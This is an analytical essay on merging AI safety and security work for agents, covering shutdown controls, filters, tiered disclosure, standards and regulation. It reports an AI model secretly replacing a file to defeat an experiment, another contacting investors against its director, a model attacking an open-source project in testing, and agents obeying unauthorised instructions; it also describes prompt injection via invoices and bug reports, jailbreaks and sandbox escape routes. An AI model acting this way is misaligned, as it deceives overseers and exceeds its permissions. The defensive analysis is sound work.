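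An untested patch could disable a working shutdown system, but delaying the patch leaves a known flaw open. A company can protect the system in another way until testing is finished. After the Jeep attack, Sprint blocked the researchers' route through its network, which protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the patch. Blocking a route works only if it doesn't cut off something the system needs, and it may reduce the pressure to finish the patch.

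The conflict continues during an attack. Security teams often isolate an affected computer to study it, or let an attack run to learn about the attacker. Menon and Vidalis point out that safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue. Safety engineers also can't assume that isolating one computer is safe, since other machines may depend on it. Plant operators therefore have to decide in advance which computers staff may disconnect and what state the process must be in first.

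### Who can stop an agent?

People need a way to stop an AI agent, but an outsider might use it too. Lia and Dipta's tests and the "GO" message at OpenAI showed that agents can accept instructions from someone without authority. An agent that accepts orders in ordinary messages could also accept a forged shutdown order, though neither case involved one.

The company can instead stop the agent through a separate program that cuts off its access to tools. Employees would have to log in to that program, so an instruction planted in an email couldn't trigger it. But this creates the same problem as the hospital's password, because the employee who notices the agent misbehaving at night may not have the login.

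A useful compromise is to let many employees pause the agent but only a few restart it, because a mistaken or malicious pause delays work, while a mistaken restart could cause the harm that the pause was meant to prevent. However, a long pause at the hotel company would leave invoices unpaid, and an attacker may want to stop an agent that watches for intruders.

Stopping an agent immediately isn't always safe. If the company stops an agent that has ordered a payment but not yet recorded it, the next agent may pay again. The developer should therefore define a safe stopping point for each task, as plant engineers do for a process. For the most dangerous actions, staff should still be able to stop the agent immediately and correct the records afterwards.

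### Filters, and one model released as Fable and Mythos

A programmer who asks an AI model how to exploit a flaw may want to fix it or to attack someone. Like the cockpit lock, a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish defenders from attackers, because their wording can be identical. It has to either block defenders along with attackers or allow requests that help both.

Qi and colleagues argue that safeguards such as training and content filters reduce accidental harm even though attackers can get around them. This is a good reason to keep the safeguards, but they can hinder defenders more than attackers, because an attacker may find a jailbreak while an honest defender accepts the refusal and works without the model's help.

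Anthropic's current compromise is to use information about the customer. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An application gives Anthropic evidence of who is asking and for what kind of work, which the wording of a request can't provide.

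Limiting the model to approved users moves the security problem to the application process. A criminal could impersonate a security company, steal an approved user's account or work for an approved organization. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may need the model as much as a large company does but find it harder to qualify.

Vetting the user also doesn't prevent harm from what the agent does on its own. The earlier Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body with a legitimate purpose. Approved organizations therefore still need limits on what the model can access.

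An attacker can also exploit a filter. Suppose the hotel company's filter stops the agent whenever it reads instructions for making a weapon. An attacker could hide such instructions in an invoice to stop all the company's payments, much as the thieves opened the car by jumping on its roof. The filter could limit the damage by setting aside only the suspicious invoice and letting the agent process the others. But an employee would have to check the invoices set aside, and an attacker could overwhelm that employee by sending hundreds of them.

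### Information that auditors and attackers both want

The old dilemma over whether to publish a flaw returns when AI developers explain how they supervise their agents.

Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report whether their safeguards still work over time. An auditor would need to know how much of an agent's activity the company monitors, how long staff take to respond to an alert, and which exceptions to the sandbox are in force. The same information would help an attacker, who could use the exceptions to find ways out of the sandbox and the response time to estimate how long they have before staff respond.

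They propose two tiers of disclosure. Public safety reports would contain totals or edited figures. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a company under contract, would receive the full operational data in confidence. They say current AI rules generally don't require such data at all.

For example, a company could tell the public that it responded to 95% of serious alerts within its target time, and give the auditor the target and the details of every late response. The public could see whether performance was getting worse, and an attacker would learn less about any particular weakness. But the company could also achieve a good public figure by setting a target that is far too slow. Readers would have to trust the auditor to object, and attackers would have a strong reason to steal the auditor's files.

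Two tiers of disclosure still look better than publishing everything or nothing, provided the auditor can say publicly that a safeguard is inadequate without explaining how to defeat it. The company must also keep the full data away from its own AI agents, because an agent that can change the company's code might read the alert thresholds even if they are never published.

Logs create a similar conflict inside a company. Investigators need them to see what an agent read, what it did and when. But the hotel company's agent would log suppliers' bank details and private email, so a leak would cause the third hazard in the invoice example. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* makes the same point about a controller's process model. Exposing it may pose no safety risk by itself, but it could help someone prepare an attack.

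The company could keep a plain record of the agent's actions for a long time and delete the full text of its email sooner, but it would lose some evidence if it discovered an incident late. It could also encrypt the text and require two people to open it. Both steps would protect suppliers, but Menon and Vidalis warn that encryption adds complexity and can fail, for instance when staff need the records urgently.

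Doctors had treated the Germanwings co-pilot, and one had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, but none told the authorities. German law allowed doctors to break confidentiality to avert an imminent danger. The BEA found in a survey of several countries that doctors interpret such exceptions cautiously, because the law doesn't define the danger and they fear punishment for reporting. A company should therefore specify which alerts justify opening an agent's private records. Otherwise, the employee on duty may hesitate while the agent keeps acting.

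### Testing without the safeguards

Testers sometimes have to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse requests in order to learn what it can do. This makes the test more informative but also more dangerous. If they leave the safeguards on, they may mistake a refusal for an inability to carry out an attack, and an attacker could then use a jailbreak to make the model carry it out.

Menon and Vidalis's approach fits this conflict well. The testers can favor realism inside the test and add protection outside it by isolating the test computers from the internet. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker could download tools, but putting copies of common tools on the isolated network would restore part of the realism.

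Testers can also test the model once with the safeguards off, to measure what it can do, and once with them on, to measure how well the product customers will use resists misuse. Neither result can replace the other, and a company that publishes only the result with safeguards on may give a false impression of what would happen if they failed.

### Obedience and refusal

Most of these conflicts have close precedents. An agent's stop command resembles emergency access to a medical device, and tiered disclosure extends the old practice of sharing some findings only in confidence. Precedents for the conflict between obedience and refusal are harder to find in older machines.

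A model that always obeys the person in charge is less likely to cause harm by pursuing its own idea of what is right, but it is also more useful to a criminal who is in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described this conflict between alignment and preventing misuse. A model that refuses harmful orders is less useful to a criminal, but it may also refuse a legitimate order that it has misunderstood.

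Lynch and colleagues' simulations show why disobedience is hard to judge. GPT-5.5 warned the investors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file to defeat an experiment. Both models acted against the person directing their work, but many people would welcome the warning and be alarmed by the file replacement. Training that makes models more obedient could prevent both behaviors, and the simulations don't show whether developers can remove one and keep the other.

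Older machines also block some commands. A microwave oven won't start with its door open, but its designers chose that condition in advance, and it works the same way every time. An AI model has to judge orders that its developers never considered, and its judgment can change with the wording of the order or the next version of the model. The closest precedent is a co-pilot, who must follow the captain's orders but should object to a dangerous one.

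Airlines train co-pilots to object aloud, and developers could apply a similar rule to AI models. Under this rule, the model may refuse and explain why, but it may not deceive people, alter records or secretly undo their work. Open refusal gives the company accurate feedback, so someone can correct a mistaken refusal, whereas sabotage gives the company false feedback. The rule would have forbidden Gemini's secret replacement of the file, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.5's warning was acceptable, because the model went beyond refusing when it contacted the investors. It also wouldn't stop a dishonest founder from dismissing the objection and doing the work by hand or with a more compliant model.

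## Should AI developers merge the two analyses or keep them apart?

AI developers should use one list of losses and one control structure for both analyses, but leave the search for causes to separate safety and security specialists who compare results at fixed points. The published arguments support this approach better than a full merger or full separation, though nobody has tested it at an AI company. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people who favor separation usually want distinct goals, and people who favor merging usually want the work done jointly.

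### The case for one analysis

Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, part of an engineering book, describes a full merger, in which engineers would add hostile events to the hazard analysis and malicious causes to the FMEA, and write a single set of requirements. According to the book, teams that work without contact obviously waste effort and have to redo work, but it is much less clear whether to merge the analyses or link them.

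The best reason to merge is that information can get lost between teams, as knowledge of the agents' message board did at OpenAI. If the team that first noticed the board had shared a control structure with the leaders who handled the later outage, the leaders would have seen any arrow the team added between the agents, though someone would still have had to add it.

Repairs are another reason to merge the two analyses. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff describe an "adversarial cycle" in which an attacker exploits a known flaw in a model's behavior, the developer fixes the flaw, and the fix opens a new way in. A safety team that sees only the flaw and the fix may think the problem is solved.

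Lin and colleagues define safety and security separately, by intent, but want them managed together. This would include red teaming that looks for both accidental failures and weaknesses to attack, a single incident response process, and teams that include safety engineers, security experts, lawyers and social scientists. They illustrate the distinction with hospitals, cars and chatbots but do not describe an organization that has tried managing the two together.

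### Average harm and the worst case

Qi and colleagues want developers to pursue both goals but worry that treating them as one will push one aside. Safety work focuses on average harm and security work on the worst case. If L(d, s) is the loss when a developer uses defense d in situation s, the two goals are:

- Safety: choose the d that gives the lowest average L(d, s), weighting each situation by its probability.
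- Security: choose the d that gives the lowest maximum L(d, s) over all the situations an attacker could create.

Suppose a developer can implement only one of two protections for its coding agent. A warning before risky commands would cut accidental deletions from 100 a year to 20, but an attacker could bypass it in minutes. A lock on the model's weights would prevent the most damaging theft, but only five of the 100 deletions. A team that judges protections by average harm may choose the warning, while one that plans for the worst case will choose the lock. A merged team that uses only one of these tests may never seriously consider the other protection.

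For example, a developer can watermark AI-written text by hiding a statistical signal in it that software can recognize later. Most people leave the signal alone, so it helps identify a lot of AI text, but a determined person can remove it by rewording the text. The watermark is therefore useful for safety but unreliable for security. Qi and colleagues say that lawmakers sometimes write rules suited to safety and expect them to achieve security.

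There is some evidence that one goal can crowd out the other. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses is in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are weak evidence, since Meta may have done security work that it described elsewhere or not at all. The history of medical devices is more convincing. The FDA issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, but Congress still passed a law in 2022 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity.

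Developers may also have a legal reason to record accidents and attacks separately. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails, a court might not hold it responsible. They acknowledge that this area of law is unsettled.

These are good arguments against using a single measure of success, but not against sharing a list of losses or a diagram, because a team can examine one control structure and still assess both average harm and the worst case.

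### Alignment is a third specialty

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) separates alignment from both safety and security. Khlaaf regards alignment, or whether a system does what people want, as an ordinary system requirement. The paper distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, as Netkachova and Bloomfield do, and stresses that a system can harm others even when it does exactly what its makers intended.

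For example, the hotel company could tell its agent to pay every invoice on the last permitted day. An agent that obeys is aligned with the company's wishes, and nobody has attacked it, but a small supplier might run out of cash. Testing whether the agent follows instructions would not reveal this harm.

Khlaaf also objects to borrowing security terms loosely. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, which does not test the organization's response. A developer could report that it had "red-teamed" a model and leave readers believing it had tested its defenses.

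But Khlaaf does not want the analyses kept fully apart. A threat can count as a kind of hazard, so analysts can do threat modeling within a broader safety assessment. This is close to Leveson's view that security is part of safety. Khlaaf puts safety first because threat modeling protects a system from its surroundings, so on its own it is poorly suited to finding the harm an AI system does to people.

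The 2023 paper contains little about agents that work against their owners. Its definition of safety would cover the resulting harm, but finding the cause requires people who study how models behave under pressure and during tests. An AI developer therefore must coordinate at least three kinds of specialist, which makes a full merger harder than at a chemical plant.

### A warning from industrial plants

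Industrial engineers have tried to describe how separate teams should cooperate. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually called TR 63069, is a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It gives guidance on using IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, together with IEC 62443, a series on industrial security. It treats the safety and security assessments as parts of a higher-level risk assessment and includes a section on trade-offs.

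Shortly before the technical report IEC TR 63069 was published, Peter Bernard Ladkin (2019) examined its text in a message of the same title to a system-safety mailing list. The report's most disputed idea is the "security environment", in which all the relevant protections are in place and working. Security specialists would define this environment, and safety engineers would then analyze hazards assuming that security was assured.

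This approach is attractive because safety engineers would not have to become experts on hacking. Ladkin objects that nothing in the text required anyone to check whether the security assessment was complete. At the Saudi petrochemical plant, safety engineers working this way could have assumed that nobody could tamper with the shutdown controllers. At the hotel company, they could have assumed that no invoice would contain hidden instructions, and so missed every scenario in which the agent follows them.

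Martyn Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called IEC TR 63069 "misleading" as a guide to cybersecurity in safety-critical systems. Ladkin preferred a definition from ETSI, a European standards body, which requires a list of the threats the protections are meant to stop. Safety engineers can then see what the list omits. An AI developer could also have its security team list the attacks it cannot yet stop, so that the safety team can assume they will happen.

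Ladkin also gives an example of why complete separation fails. An engineer who wants an airport's vending machines to be available at all times would keep the terminal open day and night, while a security engineer would open it only when guards were on duty. If each works alone, nobody is responsible for comparing the two requirements. The section on trade-offs in TR 63069 gives engineers a place to compare them, but a technical report is only guidance.

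The guidance may gain requirements in addition to its recommendations. In its *Framework for safety and security*, the German standards body DIN lists a project that began in April 2025 to turn the guidance into a technical specification. The third edition of IEC 61508 keeps safety and security work mostly separate. According to IEC, it has requirements on malicious action only for the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to TR 63069 for coordination.

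### What the rules on AI require

Neither the EU's code for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 explicitly requires a scenario that combines human misuse, a malfunction and the model's own behavior. The main technical guidance on AI and functional safety does not require one either.

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models was due to begin on August 2, 2026. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

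According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, a company that wants to release or significantly update such a model must first identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and repeat the process. The chapter names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

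The chapter includes all the elements of a mixed pathway. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the chapter's appendix lists capabilities such as hacking and evading human oversight, and propensities such as misalignment and unreliable performance. A company could therefore study criminal misuse, malfunction and misalignment together as sources of the same risk. It could also examine each alone, because the chapter organizes the work by risk and not by combinations of causes.

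The chapter covers models, not complete AI systems, although the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes a principle that companies should assess risks in context. A model's developer would not normally know that the hotel company lets one employee both request and approve a payment. But signatories also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, so they would have a reason to adopt joint analysis if it proves useful.

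SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what a model might do in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model might provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. One incident could involve several of these, and a developer may write a scenario that combines them, but the law does not require this. Carlucci and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the EU code defines loss of control fully enough for consistent oversight.

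Standards bodies have made more progress on AI inside conventional machines than on general-purpose AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses using AI in safety functions and using ordinary safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. It is also guidance, so it cannot require a combined safety and security scenario. The car industry has separate standards for AI errors and for attacks. For general-purpose AI, Carlucci and colleagues found in 2026 that no established risk-management standard existed.

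A developer can therefore satisfy the rules without looking for a mixed pathway. Regulators are unlikely to notice the omission, so how the developer organizes its own analyses matters more.

### Which parts to share

The evidence favors merging some parts of the work and not others.

| Part of the work | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | One list | Every team must protect against the same outcomes. |
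| Control structure | One diagram | A channel that one team discovers becomes visible to all. |
| Search for causes | Separate specialists | Each specialty has its own techniques. |
| Mixed pathways | Joint meeting | No specialist knows all the causes. |
| Choice of safeguards | One decision-maker | A protection against one cause can make another worse. |

Two earlier results, neither from an AI company, support searching separately for the causes of accidents and attacks. Howard found that searching for both together overloaded that step of the analysis, and Torkildson and colleagues found additional threats by using ordinary security techniques.

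In the joint meeting, each team should say which safeguards it relies on, and the others should say how those safeguards could fail. Suppose the safety team relies on an engineer to review an agent's code. The alignment team knows that the agent's explanation can sway the reviewer. The security team knows that an outsider can plant text in the bug report that the agent reads before writing its explanation. Each fact may look manageable alone, but together they mean an outsider could influence the review.

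### Who owns the diagram

One named person should own the control structure, because a board will not notice routine changes such as an agent gaining a new tool. Vankeirsbilck's slides, *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, list principles from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. Under these principles, the board is ultimately accountable for safety and security, and the organization defines how it governs each of them and the interaction between them.

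The owner needs to understand the system and be able to delay a launch. A product manager usually has the knowledge but also has a deadline to meet. A security or safety lead has less reason to hurry but may favor one specialty. A systems engineer who reports to the executive responsible for risk is probably the best choice at a large company. Any team should be able to add a hazard or a channel, and nobody should be able to delete another team's entry without that team's agreement.

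When one company develops the model and another, such as a hotel company, builds the agent, each needs its own diagram. The hotel company knows who approves payments, while the developer knows how often the model ignores restrictions in tests. The hotel company should ask for those test results and tell the developer about any failures it sees. Otherwise, each could rely on a safeguard the other doesn't have.

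### When to update it

SB 53 requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. A yearly review is reasonable for a policy document but much too slow for a control structure diagram, because a company can replace a model overnight. The diagram's owner should update it before a new model, tool or permission goes into use, and after any incident.

Johnson and Kelly point out that several major security patches can appear in less time than it takes to reanalyze a system. They propose linking the safety and security teams' records, so that a change to a vulnerability updates the hazards connected to it. If someone found a flaw in OpenAI's package server, for example, the team could follow the link to the hazard of an agent acting on outside systems, recheck that hazard, and leave the others for later.

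Updates triggered by events will still miss the gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues described, so developers also need to regularly compare the diagram with the permissions in force, perhaps monthly for an agent that can change live systems.

### What security staff can share

Johnson and Kelly warn that attackers can use a detailed safety argument to find the system's weaknesses. Their framework therefore includes steps to restrict what the teams share.

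Security staff can usually describe the effect of a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. They might say, "Assume until Friday that an outsider can change anything in the delivery database." The safety team can then check which payments depend on that database and suspend them without seeing the exploit code. It also needs to know whether an attacker can trigger the failure at will and whether the same attack disables other safeguards.

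The drawback is that the safety team has to trust the warning, because it doesn't have enough information to notice if the security team has overlooked a connection. At least one person from each team should therefore have access to the full details. Johnson and Kelly also caution that someone trained in only one field may be overconfident about the other, so these people should work through the details together.

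### What it costs

No study has compared the cost of merged and linked analyses of the same AI system. Little practical evidence supports the claim that joint work saves money overall. Google's pilot took two engineers five months part-time, but it left out attackers.

Security staff's time may be the scarcest resource. Johnson and Kelly note that methods such as SAHARA take a lot of time because everyone has to attend the same sessions. In an invented example, a developer has one security engineer and ten agents to analyze in a quarter of about 65 working days. If a merged analysis needs the engineer for five days per agent, it takes 50 days of the engineer's time. Separate analyses take 30 days if the engineer spends two days alone on each agent and attends two half-day meetings about it. The advantage of separate analyses would disappear if poor communication forced the teams to repeat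 their work.

General-purpose models add to the work of analysis. Khlaaf argues that assessors should examine each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf lists 17 possible fields of use, from law to health care. A developer can reuse its tests of the model across these fields, but the controllers and the losses will differ.

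Few developers would have the resources for a full analysis of everything they sell, so they should start with agents that can move money, change live systems or contact outsiders. For an agent that only drafts text for a person to edit, a short meeting between the safety and security specialists may be enough, as long as they meet again before anyone lets the agent send what it writes.
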